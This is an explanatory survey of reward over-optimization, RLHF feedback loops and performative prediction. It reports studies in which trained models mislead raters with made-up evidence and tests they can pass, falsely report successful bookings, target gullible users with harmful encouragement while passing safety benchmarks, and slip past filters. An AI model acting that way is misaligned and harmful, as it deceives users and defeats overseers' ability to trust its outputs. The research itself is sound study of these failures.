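In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the curve would give these scores:

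| Answers sampled (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

After the gold score peaks, it falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy can't by themselves explain why the gold score falls. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then answers that the proxy scores 4 points above the mean are really 2 points above it on average, and answers that it scores 6 points above are really 3 points above. The proxy's scores are too extreme, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Another kind of error must therefore cause the fall. For example, the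 proxy may overrate answers unlike any in its training data, and optimization moves the language model towards those answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but didn't over-optimize more. Developers often penalize KL divergence during training, but in these experiments the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

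Some newer methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they are still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimizing for a given amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain is at most

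σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Even if p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 4.45σ to 4.94σ, or about 11%. A formula of this shape fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

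The proof of the ceiling assumes that developers choose the pairs of answers without knowing anything about which answers are good. Repeating the RLHF cycle breaks this assumption because an improved model writes the new answers, so the ceiling may not apply.

### Does repeating the cycle help?

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole cycle four times with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons of the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions.

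The proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. At high KL divergence, the gold score fell below its starting level in the first round, but after four rounds it stayed above that level under every tested method of combining the data.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds gave the best results. Part of the improvement came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But when Wolf and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the fourth round was still much better than the first, so fresh comparisons also helped. The first round may also have been unusually weak, as 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues found useful.

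It was also safest to restart from the original language model in every round and train it against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. A better reward model can't easily repair a language model that has already learned to exploit a worse reward model, partly because by then its outputs vary too little for further training to be effective.

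Fresh comparisons can also become less informative. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the first cycle amplified an unwanted bias until nearly all the model's answers showed it. In the next set of comparisons, both answers usually had the bias, so choosing between them no longer trained the reward model to favour it. Later rounds therefore amplified the bias less, but also improved answer quality less.

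All these experiments use a fixed judge. Real raters get tired and disagree, and a policy might learn to mislead them or change what they want. Four rounds with people could therefore give different results.

### When the model chooses what people label

Labels cost money, so developers often use active learning, in which people label the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. This makes each label more informative but makes the labeled set less representative of the data as a whole.

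Suppose 90% of photos are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 30% error rate. The overall error rate is 3.9%. If the model selects equal numbers of easy and hard photos for labelling, its error rate on the labelled set is 15.5%. The developer can correct this by weighting each easy photo by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each hard one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 3.9%.

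Correcting the statistical bias in active learning doesn't always improve the trained model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that the bias can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks. A likely reason is that two distortions can partly cancel in a large network. The network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its errors look smaller than they are, while a surplus of hard examples makes them look larger. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignores this bias.

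Christiano and colleagues used active learning in their RLHF system. They trained three reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### When labellers use language models

People hired to label data may use a language model for some of the work. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than online workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Workers paid by the task have an obvious reason to use such a tool. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of workers used a language model on a summarizing task. Language models are well suited to summarizing, so the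 share may have been lower on other tasks, and the estimate is weak evidence about labelling today.

When a label has a clear right answer, help from a model may simply make it more accurate, but on matters of judgement it can sway the person labelling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave workers suggestions from a language model on tasks with several reasonable answers. The workers were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models then scored significantly better when the researchers tested them against those labels.

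Suppose a model and unaided workers agree on the labels for 70 out of 100 posts. If workers who see the model's answers adopt them for half of the other 30, agreement rises to 85, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who tests the model against these labels will overestimate its accuracy, and one who uses them for training will train the next model on some of the old model's answers as if they were human judgments.

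## Can a system learn to change the people who judge it?

Training on human approval rewards whatever makes people approve, and giving better answers is only one way to do that. A system can also tell people what they like to hear, mislead them about the quality of its work, or change what they want or believe.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to open a restaurant whose rent would take half of her income. The chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by praising the plan, because she enjoys the praise. It can invent figures showing that most successful restaurants pay this much, so that she mistakes a bad answer for a good one. Or it can make her more comfortable with risk over months of conversation, until she gives high ratings to advice she would once have called reckless.

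If she had time to look up the figures, she would see that they were invented. Checking wouldn't help against the change in her taste for risk, because her later approval is sincere. That change is also a form of concept shift, since she now rates the same answers differently. In practice the effects overlap, because invented figures also change a belief, but a false belief about one answer affects later ratings less than a lasting change in what she values.

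### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving its answers.

RLHF can turn a mild preference among raters into a consistent habit in the model. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices will score agreeable answers log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. Further training then favours agreement whenever it lowers the quality score by less than 0.41 points, which may be the case for most prompts.

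In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined fresher data and changes to memory with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

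For example, if the primary signal deducts 2 points for a flattering answer and users' ratings add 3, flattery raises the total reward once the ratings carry more than 40% of the weight. Several small changes could together push the ratings' weight past that point, even if no single change would.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' positive reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

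The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had just optimized the model for the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both the training and the test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

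This case shows that user ratings can mislead a developer about a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI removed only the new signal.

### Raters who became more often wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate, using two tasks with known right answers.

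In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

In the second task, a model wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They meant this to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

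The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced each answer. They had three minutes for each argument or ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
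|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, raters judging the trained model were right less than half the time.

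After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the raters' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

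The raters had not become careless. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setup. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

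However, raters had only three minutes, and reading a full 5,000-token passage (about 3,700 words) in that time would take several times normal reading speed. The question-answering result therefore applies to raters who can't check an argument fully. In the programming task, the reward did not penalize errors that the two simplest tests missed, so the model was not trained to fix errors that raters were also likely to miss. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or time.

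New human feedback may not correct this problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimization, the gold score eventually fell, so a developer who collected new labels could have noticed the decline. In this case, new labels would have shown an improvement. Developers need judgements from people with more time or better tools, or a check that doesn't depend on a person's impression.

Misleading answers were also hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. It detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the models that had become misleading through RLHF.

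### Singling out vulnerable users

Hired raters are usually anonymous to the model, but a chatbot may have a lot of information about its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a chatbot trains directly on users' ratings. Other language models simulated all the users. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training.

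1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, each of whom starts with a different message.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The system treats the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The updated chatbot then starts a new round.

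The researchers built four settings in which harmful behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | Encourage the user |
| Booking | Apparent success, although the booking tool always failed | Report a false success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
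| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds. In the therapy and politics settings it told people what they liked to hear, and in the booking setting it misled them with false bookings. The advice setting comes closest to changing the user, because the chatbot's replies affected what the simulated person did and therefore how they rated the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values.

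Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers also mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice.

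Such a small minority can matter because the chatbot can tell its users apart. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would average 2.14 and sound advice 7.90, so it would learn to give sound advice. But if it encourages only the gameable 2% and gives everyone else sound advice, its average rating rises to 8.02. Training rewards even this small gain, and the other 98% of users have no reason to complain because they still get sound advice.

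The chatbot also learned to tell users apart when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this even faster. When there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, it had to identify users from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

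### When safeguards hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in ordinary safety-training examples. Even at 75% of the training data, these did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could reassure a developer without making vulnerable users any safer.

Those tests were already poor at detecting the harmful chatbots, which often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

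The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used a written set of principles and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, a subtler tactic that the filter had trouble detecting.

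In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by generalizing from borderline examples the filter had accepted. Self-play with an imperfect filter has a similar weakness.

When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer, so these justifications may not show a deliberate strategy. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

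Their experiments show that a model can learn targeted manipulation through training when the ratings reward it, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. However, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to reveal much about slower forms of influence.

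### A recommender that changes its users

A system can get more reward by influencing a person gradually if its early actions make that person easier to please later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

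They tested this with simulated users who received 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum of 75%.

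The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each action. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. For the next quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, even though they seldom clicked on them. This polarized the users and made later left-wing recommendations more successful. The recommender tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

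The strategy works because the system can lose a few clicks at first and gain more later. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise a user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. The system loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks by showing them, but the user then clicks about 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 more times over the next 15 left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves. They based it on research into social media but greatly simplified it, so their simulation can't show how real users would respond. The simulation does show that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such an effect if one exists, even though nobody programmed it to polarize users.

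The problem also differs from an agent altering its own reward function. The recommender still gets the same reward for every click, but the user changes. A safeguard that only protects the reward function therefore wouldn't stop the recommender from changing the user. Designers could instead score recommendations with a fixed model of the user's preferences, but the model would go out of date. If a user became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it would keep acting on their old interests.

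### By whose preferences should we judge it?

When a person's preferences change, it becomes unclear which ones a system should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food, so the assistant cannot respect both her earlier wish and her present one.

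Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's cognitive state, c, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a that moves the world from state s to s′ has the reward R(c, s, a, s′), and it may also change c. Over H steps, a designer could maximize any of these totals:

- **Real-time reward:** Σ R(cₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which judges each step by the person's state at that moment
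- **Initial reward:** Σ R(c₀, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which judges every step by their state at the start
- **Final reward:** Σ R(c_H, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which judges every step by their state at the end

Real-time reward can encourage manipulation, even though it sounds reasonable. In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who initially hates them. The first exposure has a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one has a reward of 100. After H exposures, the total is 100(H − 2). For any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

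Using Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he started out sceptical. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep him believing. If he later lost interest on his own, the system would try to convert him back. Retraining it on his latest preferences might not help, because by then he might sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

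Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead to a result the person hates. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that pushes him into that life would be serving his original ambition, but he would come to dislike the life and rate every further step at −10.

The final reward objective does not count any earlier objections, so it can reward manipulation even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF for language models resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has persuaded or flattered them, that influence affects their judgement.

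They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course and can still reward influence |
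| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the current step, ignoring later ones | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

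After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people later regret, much as a longer view can discourage clickbait that makes users lose trust in a site. But it also gives a system more time to benefit from changing people, as in Bob's case. If users come to enjoy the flattery, their measured long-term satisfaction will be high.

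### Isn't all education a change in preferences?

A good teacher can make a pupil love a subject that once bored them, and therapy often aims to change how a person thinks. A rule against influencing people's preferences would forbid both. Carroll and colleagues accept this point and note that influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also show that the same mathematics as in Bob's case can describe a situation where the influence seems desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a system is teaching or manipulating.

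The "unambiguously desirable" objective is meant to allow good influence without defining it. It accepts a policy only if every set of preferences the person has or could come to have rates that policy at least as highly as inaction. Suppose a boy values a course of piano lessons at −5 beforehand, but would value it at 20 afterwards. The test rejects the lessons because his earlier preferences rate them below inaction. If he had wanted to learn and valued them at 5 beforehand, the test would accept them, because both his earlier and later preferences would favor them. But if he could also come to hate the piano and value the lessons at −5, the test would reject them.

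The education objection rules out banning all influence, but it doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. In education, an independent check such as a piano exam can help. The exam measures how well the boy plays, and his score doesn't rise just because he has become easier to please. A chatbot that trains on the approval of people it has influenced has no such check, and for therapy or political opinions there may be no exam that everyone accepts.

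People may also have preferences about how they change. The boy might welcome a teacher who inspires him but object to one who deceives him, even if he ends up equally fond of the piano either way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't represent such preferences directly, and suggest using reward functions that score the change from one set of preferences to another. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of which changes are legitimate.

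### When beliefs come back as evidence

Influence can also build up across a group. If an AI system learns a belief from its users and repeats it to them, they may treat the answer as independent support for the belief, even though it came from them. They then express the belief more confidently, and the system learns from them again.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this process and defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In the model, people and AI systems estimate an unknown quantity and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The critical point is

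(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

where N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the people and the AI systems trust each other. The left-hand side acts much like a loop gain, with a change in behaviour at 1.

The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's beliefs approached the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in every simulation.

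According to this formula, a large group can lock in a false belief even when trust is low. With 101 agents and equal trust in both directions, the critical level of trust is 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With 10,001 agents, it is 0.01.

These results come from simulated agents, so they don't show that real users are close to such a threshold. People can also check claims against the world, and they may notice when a chatbot is only repeating their own opinion. The researchers propose falling diversity in a group's beliefs as an observable sign of lock-in. This sign is ambiguous by itself, because beliefs also become more alike when a group learns the truth.

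## What happens when a deployed model is retrained on data it has changed?

A model can change its own data even when nobody rates its answers. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default. The bank then trains its next model on records that include this effect, and uses that model to set new rates.

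*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Economists studied such predictions decades earlier. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves because people act on them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle account for this reaction. For example, suppose some voters like to back a winner, so a candidate's vote share is 42% plus a quarter of the share forecast. A forecast of 56% then comes true, because a quarter of 56 is 14, and 42 + 14 = 56.

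Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), explain why there is a forecast that equals the outcome it causes. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, a curve with no jumps must meet the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

### Two meanings of "best"

A machine learning model makes predictions about many people at once, so Perdomo and colleagues describe its effects with a distribution map rather than a single curve. The map is a function D(θ) that gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In the bank's case, D(θ) covers what applicants report about themselves and whether they repay at the interest rates that model θ leads to.

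A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a data point, ℓ is the loss and E means the average. The parameters θ appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the data.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it fits the data produced by its own deployment at least as well as any other model would. Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, and replacing the model with the one that fits those data best. If this process reaches a stable model, the model stops changing.

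A developer can test for stability by collecting new data, refitting the model and checking whether the result differs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing for optimality is much harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in its data contradicts it, even though a better model may exist.

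### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each flip, the model sees a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts a chance of heads of 0.5 + θX. The true chance is

0.5 + μX + εθX

The term μX is the coin's own bias, and εθX is the effect of the forecast. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. If the current model has parameter θ, the best fit to the data it produces is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

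| Deployed θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance of heads | Best fit to the new data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.194 |
| 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 | 0.248 | 0.1886 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.267 | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, but the optimal model has a lower loss despite being overconfident. Its more extreme forecasts make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. If a developer deployed the optimal model and then retrained it, the parameter would fall to 0.267, and further retraining would move it closer to 0.25.

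Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing the loss: learning, which fits the current data better, and steering, which changes the data so that they are easier to fit. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by 0.007, but the resulting change in the coin reduces the loss by 0.011.

Steering outcomes can reduce a model's prediction loss without helping anyone. A lender could predict defaults very accurately by charging risky borrowers so much that nearly all of them default.

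### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions.

- The data respond gradually to the model. If two models' parameters differ by 1, the earth mover's distance between the distributions they produce is at most ε. This distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how far the earth must travel, on average, to turn one pile into the other. If the second model makes everyone watch half a minute longer, the distance is half a minute.
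- The loss is smooth. Its gradient is the slope that training follows downhill. If a data point moves by 1, or the parameters do, the gradient changes by at most β.
- The loss is strongly convex. As a function of the parameters it is a bowl, and it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. A larger γ means a steeper bowl.

If εβ/γ is below 1, then after t rounds the distance from the stable model θ_S satisfies

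‖θ_t − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖

The ratio εβ/γ is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2. The actual gain is also 0.2, since the distance from the stable value falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002. A ratio of 0.5 guarantees that the distance shrinks a hundredfold within 7 rounds, compared with 44 rounds for a ratio of 0.9.

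The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data θ produces, and let G(φ) be the same for φ.

1. The two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart.
2. At G(φ), the average gradient on φ's data is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit to them. On θ's data, the gradient at the same point can therefore be at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. The best fit to θ's data is G(θ). Strong convexity means that at any distance r from this point, the gradient is at least γr. The gradient at G(φ) is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
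4. Combining the last two steps gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If the ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it.

### When it keeps alternating

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the three conditions is not met. Suppose a school gives all its students the same predicted probability of graduating, θ. If θ is below 0.5, the school pays for tutoring and everyone graduates, so the outcome is 1. If θ is 0.5 or more, the school doesn't pay for tutoring and nobody graduates, so the outcome is 0. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining changes the forecast to 1, then back to 0, and keeps alternating between the two.

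No stable forecast exists here, because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the forecast. With squared error, the optimal forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25. These numbers come from an example by Perdomo and colleagues. The problem also matters in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that schools and doctors often decide whom to help by comparing a prediction with a cut-off.

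If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the model barely affects the data. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = 0.01θ. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1, and never reaches the only stable value, 0, unless it starts there.

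### How far is the stable model from the optimal one?

Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model is within a certain distance of every optimal one:

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here θ_O is an optimal model and L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by 1. In the coin example, if θ lies between 0 and 0.5, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

The bound is useless when it is wider than the range of possible parameters. If γ were 0.1 instead of 2, the bound would be 4, but two values between 0 and 0.5 can differ by at most 0.5. The bound is also useless if L has no limit, as with squared error on outcomes that can be arbitrarily large. A developer can shrink the bound by adding a penalty that increases γ, but the bound then applies to the stable and optimal models for the penalized loss, not the original one.

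Finding the optimal model is usually harder than finding a stable one. Even when all three conditions hold and retraining converges, the performative risk can be shaped like a hill instead of a bowl, so going downhill from the stable model may lead away from the optimum.

### Strategic classification

People sometimes respond to a model deliberately. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. In strategic classification, an institution deploys a classifier, and people change their features to get a better result. This is a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) describes people's features after they respond to model θ.

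Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants want a lower predicted risk of default. An applicant with features x can change them to x′ at a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so changes are cheaper when ε is large. The best response is

x′ = x − εθ

For example, if ε is 0.1 and the model gives a weight of 2 to the number of open credit lines, each applicant reduces that feature by 0.2 on the model's scale. With a weight of 3, each would reduce it by 0.3. A change in the weights therefore shifts every applicant's features by ε times that change, so the distribution map meets the first condition of the theorem.

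The simulation began with real records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but did not converge when ε was large. A version that took only one step of gradient descent per round also converged at small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the condition in its proof. A loop may therefore settle even if it doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee convergence.

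The bank's data were real, but the applicants' behaviour was simulated. Every simulated applicant knew the model's weights and responded by the same formula, and the changes they made had no effect on whether they repaid. A real applicant who reduces her debts to improve her score may also become less likely to default.

### Finding a stable model by other means

When εβ/γ exceeds 1, retraining may fail to find a stable model even though one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model in this case is PPAD-hard, meaning that any efficient method for it would also efficiently find Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum. Computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist. The problem is hard even at ratios only slightly above 1 if the developer wants a precise enough answer.

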